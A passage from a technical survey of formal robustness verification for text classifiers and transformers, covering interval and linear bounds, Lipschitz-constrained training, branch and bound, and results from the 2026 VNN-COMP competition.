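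Certified radii were much larger when each word was represented by only a few numbers. With five-number embeddings learned along with the task, the average radius was 28 percent of the diameter. With ten-number embeddings, the radius for some film reviews exceeded the diameter, so the certificate covered replacing a word with any other word. Current language models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per token.

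A ball wide enough to include a word's synonym may also include an antonym that should change the answer. As La Malfa and colleagues note, embeddings like GloVe place "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in the same contexts. A list can exclude the antonym, although a loose box around the list may include it again. One remedy is counter-fitting, which moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms farther apart. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found that it increased the number of examples their verifier could prove by up to 33.2 percent.

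### The first experiments on text

Two teams brought verification to text classifiers in 2019. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Robin Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word of a text at once. Each word could be replaced by up to eight of its nearest neighbors among counter-fitted embeddings, after a language model removed those that made the text implausible. The median film review had 10^31 variants. The verifier drew a box around the embeddings of the permitted words at each position and propagated intervals through the network. Treating the positions as independent adds no imprecision at the input in this setting, because every combination of permitted words belongs to the prompt set. The only imprecision there comes from points in each box that don't correspond to any permitted word.

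Jia and colleagues considered the simpler approach of giving neighboring words the same embedding, so that swapping them could have no effect. But a word's neighbors have other neighbors, which would also need that embedding. Following these links put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They compared an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text, with one trained to keep its certified worst-case loss low. For the ordinary network, the verifier certified 0.1 percent of reviews and only 7.9 percent survived an attack, so it was fragile. For the network trained for certification, the two figures nearly matched, at 74.2 and 75.0 percent, but accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89 to 81 percent. A third network, trained on randomly substituted texts, survived the attack on 35.2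 percent of reviews, but the verifier certified only 0.3 percent, so its true robustness is unknown. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

Certified accuracy depended heavily on how tightly each box fitted its words. The successful models passed each word's GloVe vector through an extra learned layer before the verifier computed the box, so training could arrange the embeddings to make the boxes tight. Without this layer, or with the box computed before it, no convolutional network got above 52.2 percent certified accuracy on the development data.

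Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed fewer changes, and in many cases could check the true result by trying every variant. Their classifiers were shallow convolutional networks. In one test on film-review sentences, an attacker could make up to three changes, each replacing a word with a synonym from a paraphrase database or a character with one next to it on an American keyboard. The table gives the results as percentages of test sentences.

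| Change and training | Correct, unchanged text | Correct under attack | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Characters, on attacks | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Characters, for verification | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Synonyms, ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Synonyms, on attacks | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Synonyms, for verification | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

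The second row is the best argument for verification in either paper. A model trained on attacks looked about as robust as the verified one when the testers ran the same attack, but checking every variant revealed failures on most sentences. In one of them, changing "seen" to "sern" changed the model's verdict on a film from negative to positive. The attack missed few failures with synonyms, probably because a sentence had at most 5,136 synonym variants, compared with 1.4 million character variants.

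The interval verifier nearly matched the full check on models trained for it, and needed only two passes through the network per sentence. On models trained in other ways, its bounds were very loose and it failed to verify most examples. Both teams got their good results from small models they had trained to be easy to verify.

Later researchers kept the basic design. Casadio and colleagues list interval and zonotope certificates for recurrent networks, transformers and other text classifiers, each with at most about a million parameters. One method trains the embeddings so that each word's synonyms fit in a smaller box. Another checks a different property, that deleting words from the input does not make the model more confident.

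### Insertions and deletions

All of these shapes assume a fixed number of positions. If an attacker inserts one word at the start, every later word shifts one position, and a box around the original word at each position does not contain the new text. The usual measure for such changes is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

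LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses a bound on the effect of each edit instead of regions. It computes a number G such that no single edit can change the classifier's margin, the lead of one class over another, by more than G. A text with margin m therefore provably keeps its class under up to m/G edits, rounded down. For example, a text with a margin of 2.5 keeps its class under up to two edits if G = 1.

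They compute G for convolutional networks that sum the filter results over all positions, so shifting tokens along the text doesn't by itself change the sum. G is a product with one factor for each stage of the network. The factor for the embedding stage is the length of the longest embedding (the most an insertion can add) or the largest distance between two embeddings (the most a replacement can change), whichever is greater. The later factors come from the sizes of the weights.

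On AG News, a collection of news reports sorted by topic, LipsLev certified 38.8 percent of texts against any one character edit and 13.9 percent against any two. Checking every single-character edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed that 62.1 percent of texts actually withstood any one edit. That check took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. However, the models were weak, with one convolutional layer and 74.8 percent accuracy on this task. In a separate comparison on film-review sentences, ordinary training gave accuracies of 86 to 89 percent but no certificates. Forcing G to 1 during training allowed the method to certify 7 to 11 percent of sentences, but accuracy fell to between 63 and 67 percent, compared with 56 percent for always giving the same answer.

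Abad Rocamora and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard to extend to transformers. First, a transformer receives tokens rather than characters, and one typo can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so the extension would first need a bound on how much an edit can change the tokenizer's output. Second, standard attention has no finite G over all possible inputs. A bound over a limited region is possible, but nobody has a simple way to convert such bounds from distances between vectors to edits.

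Another approach changes the system and accepts a small chance of error. *RS-Del* (2023) describes a classifier that randomly deletes tokens, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote. Suppose each token has probability p of deletion and the winning class gets a share μ of the votes. If an attacker replaces r tokens, all of them disappear with probability p^r, and the classifier then sees the same text as before. The winning class's share after any r edits is therefore at least

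μ − 1 + p^r.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the bound is 0.54 after five edits and 0.48 after six, so a majority survives any five edits. The same formula covers insertions and deletions. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies this kind of certificate to text classification and shows that, for a given number of edits, the bound is lowest when all of them are replacements. The underlying model can be of any kind, because the proof doesn't depend on its internals. But the system has to classify a text with most of its tokens missing. The certificate also holds only with a chosen probability, because the system estimates μ from a sample.

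### Regions defined by meaning

People who want a guarantee about a question usually want it to cover every way of asking that question. Casadio and colleagues tried to build regions that do this. They used Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and then reduced the vector to 30 numbers. Their proof covered the small classifier that takes these numbers as input, but not the transformer. One classifier had to recognize questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that a chatbot could disclose what it is, and another had to recognize medical questions.

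For each sentence of the relevant class, they drew either a small cube around its vector or what they call a semantic subspace. To make a semantic subspace, they generated variants of the sentence with typos, altered words or automatic paraphrases, then drew a box around the resulting vectors, rotated to fit them more tightly. They measured the percentage of regions a verifier could prove and the percentage of new variants that fell inside any region. The table gives both for ordinary classifiers and a verifier called ERAN.

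| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Box around variants | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The verifier proved nearly all the smallest cubes for medical questions, but they contained just 10 of 11,209 new variants. Increasing the radius tenfold captured many more sentences, but it multiplied the volume by 10^30, and most proofs failed. On medical questions, the verifier proved ten times as many of the boxes around variants as of the larger cubes, even though the boxes had about 200 times the volume, so the direction in which a region extends matters as well as its size. Training the medical classifier on worst-case points inside such boxes, and using α,β-CROWN, raised the proved share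 to 88 percent. A weaker verifier that accepts both zonotopes and rotated boxes proved 56 percent of the zonotopes and 29 percent of the rotated boxes.

The coverage figures probably overstate the method's coverage of real questions, since the same kinds of automatic rewriting produced both the boxes and the test sentences. If a person phrases the question in a new way, its vector may fall outside every box. A deployed system could at least detect such cases, because checking whether a vector lies inside a box is easy.

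A sentence that falls inside a box where it doesn't belong is harder to detect. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase a message that ended by asking whether the other party was human. One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. A box drawn to include this sentence covers the wrong meaning, and the verifier then proves that the classifier labels everything inside it as a question about being human. Even with perfect paraphrases, the transformer may place unrelated sentences close together. If the proved class is "dangerous", this causes some needless refusals, but if it is "safe", a dangerous request can fall inside a region that the verifier has correctly proved the classifier will label safe.

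## Why do bounds loosen with depth, and can training keep them tight?

In tests by Shi and colleagues, certified radii shrank with each added layer, while the distance to the nearest word that changed the model's answer stayed about the same. The radii shrank mainly because the verifier lost precision at every layer and these losses compounded, not because deeper models were much more fragile.

### How the errors build up

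Interval propagation bounds each number separately, so it loses track of how numbers computed from the same input vary together, and this loss can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer rotates the point they form by 45 degrees. Each new coordinate is the sum or difference of the old ones divided by √2, so interval propagation gives it a range of ±1.41. If the next layer rotates the point back, the true range of each number is ±1 again, but the computed range is ±2. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed range is ±1,024.

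Linear bounds avoid this loss because the two rotations cancel when the verifier substitutes one into the other. They lose precision at nonlinear operations, which they enclose one at a time, and they lose more when the range computed for the operation's input is wider. For a ReLU whose input lies between −r and r, the upper line is too high by as much as r/2. For a product of two numbers between −r and r, any plane that bounds it from above is too high by at least r² at the center. Doubling the ranges therefore doubles the error at a ReLU and quadruples it at a product. These errors widen the ranges in the next layer, so more of its ReLUs have inputs that might cross zero and therefore need bounding lines.

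With plain intervals, this growth is too fast for deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports the certified accuracy of interval bounds on BERT as "N.A.", because the intervals grew exponentially with depth until they were useless. On a shallow convolutional network, intervals certified 69 percent of film reviews against word substitutions. The team therefore used intervals only for a small network placed in front of BERT, and covered BERT itself by adding random noise and taking a vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

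### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear bounds are tighter than intervals, and choosing the lines well tightens them further. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) establishes a limit on this improvement. The tightest convex shape around a ReLU's curve is a triangle, formed by the two arms of the ReLU and the straight line between their end points. The best bound consistent with all the triangles in a network is the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. The paper proves that no method that encloses each nonlinear function separately in a convex shape can beat this bound. The limit applies to CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes, however they choose their lines.

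The earlier example y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, shows why. Its true maximum is 0.5, but the best linear bound was 0.75. At x = 0, the first neuron's real output is 0.5, but the triangle around it allows 0.75. The triangle around the second neuron allows 0. Neither triangle excludes this combination, so no method in the family can prove a bound below 0.75.

To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to test small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the radius certified by the best possible relaxation was typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack, unless the network had been trained for certification. For one network trained on attacks, an exact solver with a time limit found that an attacker could cause errors on 16 to 34 percent of test images. The best relaxation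 could prove only that the figure was at most 62 percent, and a fast method gave a bound of 71 percent. For a network of the same shape trained for certification, the exact figure was 14.5 percent and the relaxation gave 17.2 percent. Training for certification had removed most of the looseness but raised the error on unchanged images from 3.3 to 4.1 percent.

Methods outside this family can pass the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a fast verifier that does so by bounding each neuron as a function of all its inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum. The theorem also assumes that the functions in a layer have separate inputs, which is true of ReLUs but not of attention scores, since those all depend on the same query.

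### Adding up worst cases that cannot happen together

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) derives a related limit that does cover the products in attention. Near a given input, a smooth function is the sum of a linear part and a curved remainder. Linear bounds with suitable slopes match the linear part exactly, so the looseness comes from the remainder.

Suppose an operation squares a number that can range from −ω to ω. Any line that lies above the square at both ends has a height of at least ω² in the middle, where the true value is 0. The unperturbed input sits in the middle of every operation's range, so the allowances for all the operations add up there, and the final bound is at least their sum. (An operation that curves the other way adds nothing.) The true worst case is the largest total that the remainders reach together at a single input. An input that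 makes one remainder large often leaves the others small, so this total can be far smaller than the sum of their separate maximums.

The variance inside layer normalization is the simplest case. Let a vector of d numbers move by a total Euclidean distance of at most ρ. The squared changes add up to at most ρ², so they contribute at most ρ²/d to the variance. A verifier that handles each coordinate separately must allow for almost the full distance in every coordinate, which gives (d − 1)ρ²/d. For GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the overestimate is a factor of 767. The factor depends on the shape of the region. If each coordinate could move by up to ε independently, the factor would be only about 4, because all the coordinates could move by the full amount at once.

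Tuning the slopes doesn't remove this excess. For one layer, Ataei's lower limit on the bound doesn't depend on the slopes. For several layers, its main term doesn't depend on them either, as long as the slopes approach the function's true derivatives as the region shrinks. In the earlier example of a query and a key that are exact opposites, tuning lowered the bound from 3 to 1, and no choice of slope can remove the remaining 1.

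Ataei also tested the prediction on blocks of GPT-2 small, each of which contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The test let one token at a block's input move by up to 0.2 percent of its length and measured the curved part of the block's effect on a head in the next block. The sum of separate maxima was 33 to 722 times the joint maximum, with a median of 140. At perturbations of up to 0.1 percent, the bound from CROWN was 1.3 to 2.3 times larger than that sum. These factors apply only to the curved part, which is a small share of the total effect when the perturbation is small. In a deep model, though, a verifier has to carry these errors through every later block.

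### Measurements on GPT-2's attention heads

Ataei's own certificate bounds the operations of an attention head jointly. It collects the products of all pairs of unknowns, such as an attention weight times the change in a token, in one matrix and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite. The products of any actual set of numbers satisfy this condition, and it excludes many combinations of separate worst cases that no input can produce.

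The test covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. In the comparison below, each head read five tokens, and all five token vectors could move by up to a given percentage of their length. The bounds apply to the head's output along the direction of its unperturbed output. The gap is the distance between the bound and the worst output that a search found, as a percentage of the output's actual range. A gap of 100 percent means that the bound overshoots by the full width of that range. α-CROWN is CROWN with tuned slopes.

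| Perturbation | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

CROWN's gap was 8 times that of the joint certificate at the smallest perturbation and 22 times at the largest (medians over 720 cases). When the token at the reading position stayed fixed, Ataei could compute the exact worst case, and the joint certificate's advantage was a factor of 4 to 5. The joint certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases. Tuning α-CROWN for up to 500 rounds changed the median ratio by less than 0.1 percent, as the theory predicts.

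The joint certificate takes much longer to compute than CROWN. CROWN took about a hundredth of a second per case, while the joint certificate took 22 seconds for five tokens and over six minutes for thirteen. GPT-2 accepts inputs of up to 1,024 tokens.

Even the joint certificate is accurate only for very small changes, because GPT-2's attention scores change sharply when tokens move. At a perturbation of about 0.4 percent, where Ataei puts the end of the accurate range, the bounds typically leave some position's attention weight uncertain by a factor of 2.7. At 1 percent, the factor is typically 14. At 2 percent, in a set of cases with up to thirteen tokens, the median gap was 21 percent, and only a quarter of the cases had a gap of 10 percent or less. Splitting the range of the scores and certifying each part separately can narrow the gap. On one prompt at 1 percent, doing this with 24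 runs per head reduced the median gap from 8.7 to 2.0 percent.

Swapping one token for another is a much larger change than any of these. Two embeddings with the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9 would be close neighbors, but the distance between them is 45 percent of that length, more than 100 times the accurate radius. For a short list of permitted tokens, Ataei has an exact method that doesn't need a continuous region, but it works for one head at a time.

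Ataei perturbed the normalized vectors that each head reads, separately in every layer, rather than the prompt itself. To use these certificates for a set of prompts, a verifier would first have to bound how far a change of prompt can move the vectors that reach a given head. For every head after the first layer, this requires bounding the earlier blocks too, where separate bounds are very loose.

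### Limiting sensitivity during training

The certified training described in the previous section lowers the verifier's bound on each training example. A more general approach limits how strongly the model can react to any change in its input. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. For multiplication by a matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

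*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that, given a Lipschitz constant L for the whole network, certifying an input takes one run of the model and no separate verifier. If a classifier's top score leads the next by a margin M, no change to the input shorter than M/(L√2) can alter the answer, where input and output distances are both Euclidean. For example, a margin of 2 and a constant of 10 give a radius of 0.14.

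Lipschitz bounds also loosen with depth. When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply, and when a network adds two functions, their constants add. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block with a constant of 1 gives a total of up to 2. After 24 such blocks, the bound is 2^24, or about 17 million. This product is a valid upper bound, but it is usually much too high because it covers the worst case, in which each layer's most sensitive direction lines up with the next layer's.

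Two parts of a standard transformer make tight bounds harder to get. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies token vectors by each other, so its sensitivity grows with their magnitude. Layer normalization becomes more sensitive as the entries of its input vector get closer to equal. Adding a small number to the variance keeps its Lipschitz constant finite, but the constant can still be very large.

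Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built transformers without these problems. They removed layer normalization and divided attention scores by the head's dimension d instead of √d, which keeps attention's constant at 1 or below if its input vectors have limited size. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, so the network's constant no longer grows with depth when each block's constant is 1. After every training step, they capped each weight matrix's stretching factor at a chosen value.

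The models have 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Cap on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| Ordinary model, no cap | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

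The first model is much weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. On average, it was as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary model. The model that matched the ordinary one needed four times as much training text, and its bound is vacuous.

Even a bound of 10 would certify little about individual tokens. Newhouse and colleagues measure distances by root mean square, which averages over coordinates. Under that bound, moving an embedding by 1 percent of its maximum size can change the logits by at most 0.1 on this measure. But with a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, a single logit could still change by about 22.

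### Is the obstacle the training method or sharp attention?

Predicting text may require concentrated attention, which conflicts with a low Lipschitz bound. To repeat a name that appeared once, hundreds of words earlier, an attention head has to put most of its weight on one position. If the query and key vectors have a root mean square of at most 1 and the head divides their dot products by their dimension d, every score lies between −1 and 1, so one position can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. Among 1,000 positions, none can get more than about 0.7 percent of the attention. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor allows more concentrated attention but raises the Lipschitz bound.

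Softmax itself adds little to the problem. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 for any number of positions, and reports measured values of almost exactly 1/2 on the attention scores of GPT-2 and the more recent Qwen3. Trained models therefore reach the states where softmax is most sensitive. The large amplification comes from the scores, as Ataei's measurements also indicate.

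Attention also accounts for most of the exponent of 264. By the formula that Newhouse and colleagues use, a feed-forward block with two matrices capped at 16 has a constant of at most about 227. In a model with N layers, the weighted averages dilute this, and all the feed-forward blocks together multiply the bound by no more than

(1 + 113/N)^N,

which is about 10^12 for 12 layers and less than 10^50 for any number of layers. Nearly all the rest has to come from attention. But attention's constant depends on the size of the vectors it receives, and the formula lets this size grow by the worst possible amount in every block. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest number that actually occurred inside the model was 160. The exponent is thus mostly a product of worst cases that did not occur together, and it is poor evidence of how sensitive a good language model has to be.

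Some evidence suggests that better training helps keep bounds tight. Newhouse and colleagues found that switching from AdamW, a standard optimizer, to a newer one called Muon gave the same performance at a lower bound. In small image classifiers, combining Muon with a cap on the weights cut the bound from 7,619 to 15 at equal accuracy and made the network more resistant to attacks. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare kept its bound below 2 and had a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned.

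The drop to 21 percent accuracy is the better evidence of a real conflict, since the model with a bound of 10 can't attend sharply. But the cap applied to both the feed-forward and attention matrices, so this evidence is not conclusive. An experiment that relaxed only the attention scores and kept every other part at a constant of 1 would help separate the two explanations.

The 2026 work on these methods has advanced furthest on models without attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz certificates to image models with a billion parameters, but it omits attention because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. One alternative form of attention scores tokens by the distance between query and key instead of their product. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for vectors of any size, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bound still depends on the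 length of the text. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

Ataei suggests a more targeted form of training. The number that controls the accuracy of the joint certificate has an explicit formula for each head, so training could penalize the heads where it is large without limiting the sensitivity of the whole model. Ataei has not yet trained a model this way, so it is unknown how much accuracy the model would lose.

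## Can branch and bound close the gap, and on how large a model?

When one bound for the whole region is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each case separately. The bounds get tighter because the numbers inside the network have narrower ranges in each case. For a threshold t, this method, called branch and bound, works as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound for the whole region. If it is at most t, the property holds.
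2. If not, search for an input that exceeds t. If the search finds one, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the case in two, so that every input in it belongs to at least one half.
4. Bound each half, and discard any half whose bound is at most t.
5. Pick one of the remaining cases and continue from step 2. When no cases remain, the property holds.

If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown". The method is sound however it splits, because the discarded cases together cover the whole region. It is complete only if repeated splitting eventually makes the bounds exact, which depends on what the verifier splits.

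### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a verifier can split the problem into two cases by the sign of the ReLU's input. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 0.5, but no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove a bound below 0.75. One split on the sign of x closes this gap. If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are linear and y is exactly 0.5. If x ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the input of the first lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first ReLU's upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, which is at most 0.5.

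In this example the split halves the range of x, but in a deep network the inputs that make a given neuron negative form an irregular region that is hard to maximize over. β-CROWN, a 2021 method, avoids maximizing over that region by using a multiplier, β. If z is the neuron's input and the case requires z ≤ 0, then −βz is at least zero for every β ≥ 0. Adding −βz to an upper bound therefore keeps the bound valid for this case, and the verifier can still maximize over the original region. In the example, the line 0.5x + 0.5 reaches 1 at x = 1, which the case excludes. Adding −0.5x lowers the bound to the constant 0.5. The verifier tunes these multipliers by gradient descent along with the slopes, and they are the β in α,β-CROWN.

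This kind of splitting is complete for ReLU networks, because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU, the network is linear and the bound is exact. With n ReLUs that could take either sign, there are up to 2^n cases, or about a billion for n = 30. The verifier can usually discard most cases long before fixing every sign, but some problems are still hard. In a test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on image classifiers trained for certification. It ran out of time on 5 percent of the problems overall, and on 14 percent of those for one of the six networks.

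A verifier can also split the input region. This works well for the aircraft collision networks, which have only five inputs. Early verifiers took up to several days on some of these problems and never finished others. In 2026, the three best tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Text inputs have many more dimensions. A single GPT-2 embedding has 768 coordinates, and halving the range of each one once would give 2^768 boxes, about 10^231.

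Integer programming solvers also use branch and bound, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. Sparsemax suits these solvers because it is linear once the set of positions that receive attention is fixed. Liao and colleagues used this property to get exact results for their small transformers. However, n positions have 2^n − 1 possible sets of attended positions, and ordinary language models use softmax, which has no such linear pieces.

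### Splitting products and smooth functions

No split makes a smooth function or a product linear, but each split narrows the ranges and so reduces the error. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed a general version called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB has to choose which neuron to split and at what point to split it.

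GenBaB looks for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, since the midpoint of the range is often a poor choice. It does this in advance for many possible ranges and stores the results in a table, so looking one up during verification takes almost no time. It chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds it has already computed. On a network with sine functions in place of ReLUs, GenBaB raised the share of verified problems from 4 to 60 percent.

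Splitting can tighten the bounds for attention, as the earlier example of a query and a key that are exact opposites shows. With q = t and k = −t, both between −1 and 1, the product never exceeds 0, but the best mixture of planes gives a bound of 1. After a split at q = 0, the best mixture gives 1/3 in each half. If the verifier also recomputes the range of k, the bound falls to 0, the exact maximum.

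A head with 64 such coordinates is much harder. If they vary independently, the bound on the score starts at 8, and splitting one coordinate lowers it by only 1/8. To lower the bound to 4, the verifier must split 32 coordinates in every branch, which produces 2^32 cases, or about 4.3 billion.

Ataei instead splits the attention scores, and there is only one score for each position the head reads. Each split cuts the range of one score at its midpoint, and the joint certificate from the previous section then bounds each half. If no input can satisfy the constraints of a half, the method discards that half. With 24 runs per head at a perturbation of 1 percent, this method cut the median gap between the certificate and the best attack on GPT-2 small from 8.7 to 2.0 percent. On the 24 hardest heads at a perturbation of 0.2 percent, the gap fell from 3.7 to 0.5 percent. The attack's result didn't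 change, so the whole improvement came from a tighter certificate.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which score is split. These runs split the score with the loosest softmax bounds, weighted by attention, but that score often belongs to a token whose value could not raise the output. On half of the heads, Ataei also tried a rule that uses a formula to predict the effect of every possible split and picks the best. The median gap on these heads was 1.3 percent with this rule and 2.9 percent with the simpler one.

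Splitting on scores is not complete. It removes the looseness from softmax, but the error from multiplying a varying query by a varying key can remain however narrow the score ranges become. It is also slow. At 22 seconds per run, 24 runs take about nine minutes per head and about 21 hours for all the heads of GPT-2 small, on five tokens of one prompt.

### Splitting on tokens

Even when it is complete, branch and bound with any of these splits finds only the worst case over the continuous region. In the earlier example with tokens at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), min(x1, x2) is 0 at every token but reaches 1 at (1, 1), which is in their convex hull. Given a threshold of 0.5, a complete verifier for the hull would report a counterexample such as (1, 1), although no token has that embedding. Users of such a verifier therefore have to check that a counterexample corresponds to an actual prompt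 before accepting it.

The verifier can remove the false point by splitting the list of tokens. If it separates the third token from the other two, one case is the single point (0, 2), where the quantity is 0. The other is the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0), where x2 is always 0 and so the quantity is too, which means the two cases together give the exact answer. Separating the first token instead would not help, because the line between (2, 0) and (0, 2) passes through (1, 1).

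Token splitting is complete for any finite prompt set. Every split shortens the lists, so the process must end, at the latest when each case contains a single prompt. The region is then a point, and bounding it amounts to running the model, apart from rounding errors.

In the worst case, the verifier ends up with one case per prompt. Ten positions with five synonyms each give 9.8 million cases, and because the verifier also bounds every larger case it splits, it computes about 19.5 million bounds. That is slower than running every prompt. Twenty positions give about 10^14 cases, and a free 20-token suffix with GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 10^94.

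Branch and bound saves time only if it can discard large groups of prompts together. If the verifier can settle every case after fixing two of the ten positions, with all five synonyms still allowed at the other eight, it needs to check only 25 cases. For the free suffix, even if the verifier could always settle a case in which each of the 20 positions allows 64 tokens, covering the vocabulary would take 786 groups per position, which makes 786^20, or about 10^58, cases. Two groups per position would give about a million cases, which is feasible, but each bound would then have to hold over half the vocabulary at every position at once.

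For a single attention head, splitting on one position is enough. Ataei's exact method for listed substitutions tries each allowed token at the position where the head is reading, which fixes the query. The score s_j and value v_j at every other position then depend only on the token there. The head's output, read along one direction, exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ_j exp(s_j) × (v_j − λ) > 0.

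Each term in this sum depends on one token, so choosing the token with the largest term at each position gives the largest possible sum. Searching for the λ at which this largest sum is zero gives the exact worst case. With twenty positions and five synonyms each, there are about 10^14 prompts, but each step of the search evaluates fewer than 100 terms for each of the five queries. This method doesn't work for a second layer, because the vector at each position already depends on tokens at other positions.

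### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows what these methods can do in practice. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. Each team chose among cloud machines of equal cost, and ten tools ran on a machine with one A10G graphics processor, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set the time limit for each problem, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours.

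The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that placed ninth. The best possible score in the main track was 2,400. The last two columns give the share of problems each tool solved in two of the benchmarks.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Vision transformers | Text (safeNLP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 61.5% | 100% |
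| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 55.5% | 100% |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 35.0% | 96.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 31.5% | 89.2% |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 0% | 76.2% |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck produced no incorrect results in the main track and nearly matched the winner, which draws on years of research.

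Branch and bound closes the gap on the small networks in the safeNLP benchmark, which have about 4,000 parameters and 128 ReLUs. They are the kind of classifier that Casadio and colleagues built for questions to chatbots, so the benchmark's proofs also leave out the transformer that encodes the sentence. The top two tools settled each of the 1,080 problems within 20 seconds, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, but never branches. It found the same 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 true properties.

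The vision transformers were harder, although also very small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, also replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation. For each problem, the verifier had 100 seconds to determine whether the classification of a small image could change if every pixel moved by at most 1/255 of its range. The team had removed most problems that an attack could refute and those that simple linear bounds could easily prove, so the 61.5 percent is α,β-CROWN's success rate on the harder cases.

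One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems. This is weak evidence that ACT is better at verifying transformers, because almost all known counterexamples had been removed, and a program that always answered "true" would also have scored 100 percent. ACT placed tenth overall and gave incorrect results on two other benchmarks.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, so parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. This is probably because a small change to an image leaves most ReLUs on the same side of zero, where they need no relaxation, while a transformer's softmax and products are nonlinear everywhere. The number of inputs that can vary also matters. Some other networks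 in the competition had more than 60 million parameters but only two to five inputs.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a generative language model. One new benchmark, "smart turn", has no description yet, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples for all 50 of its problems.

### The largest models so far

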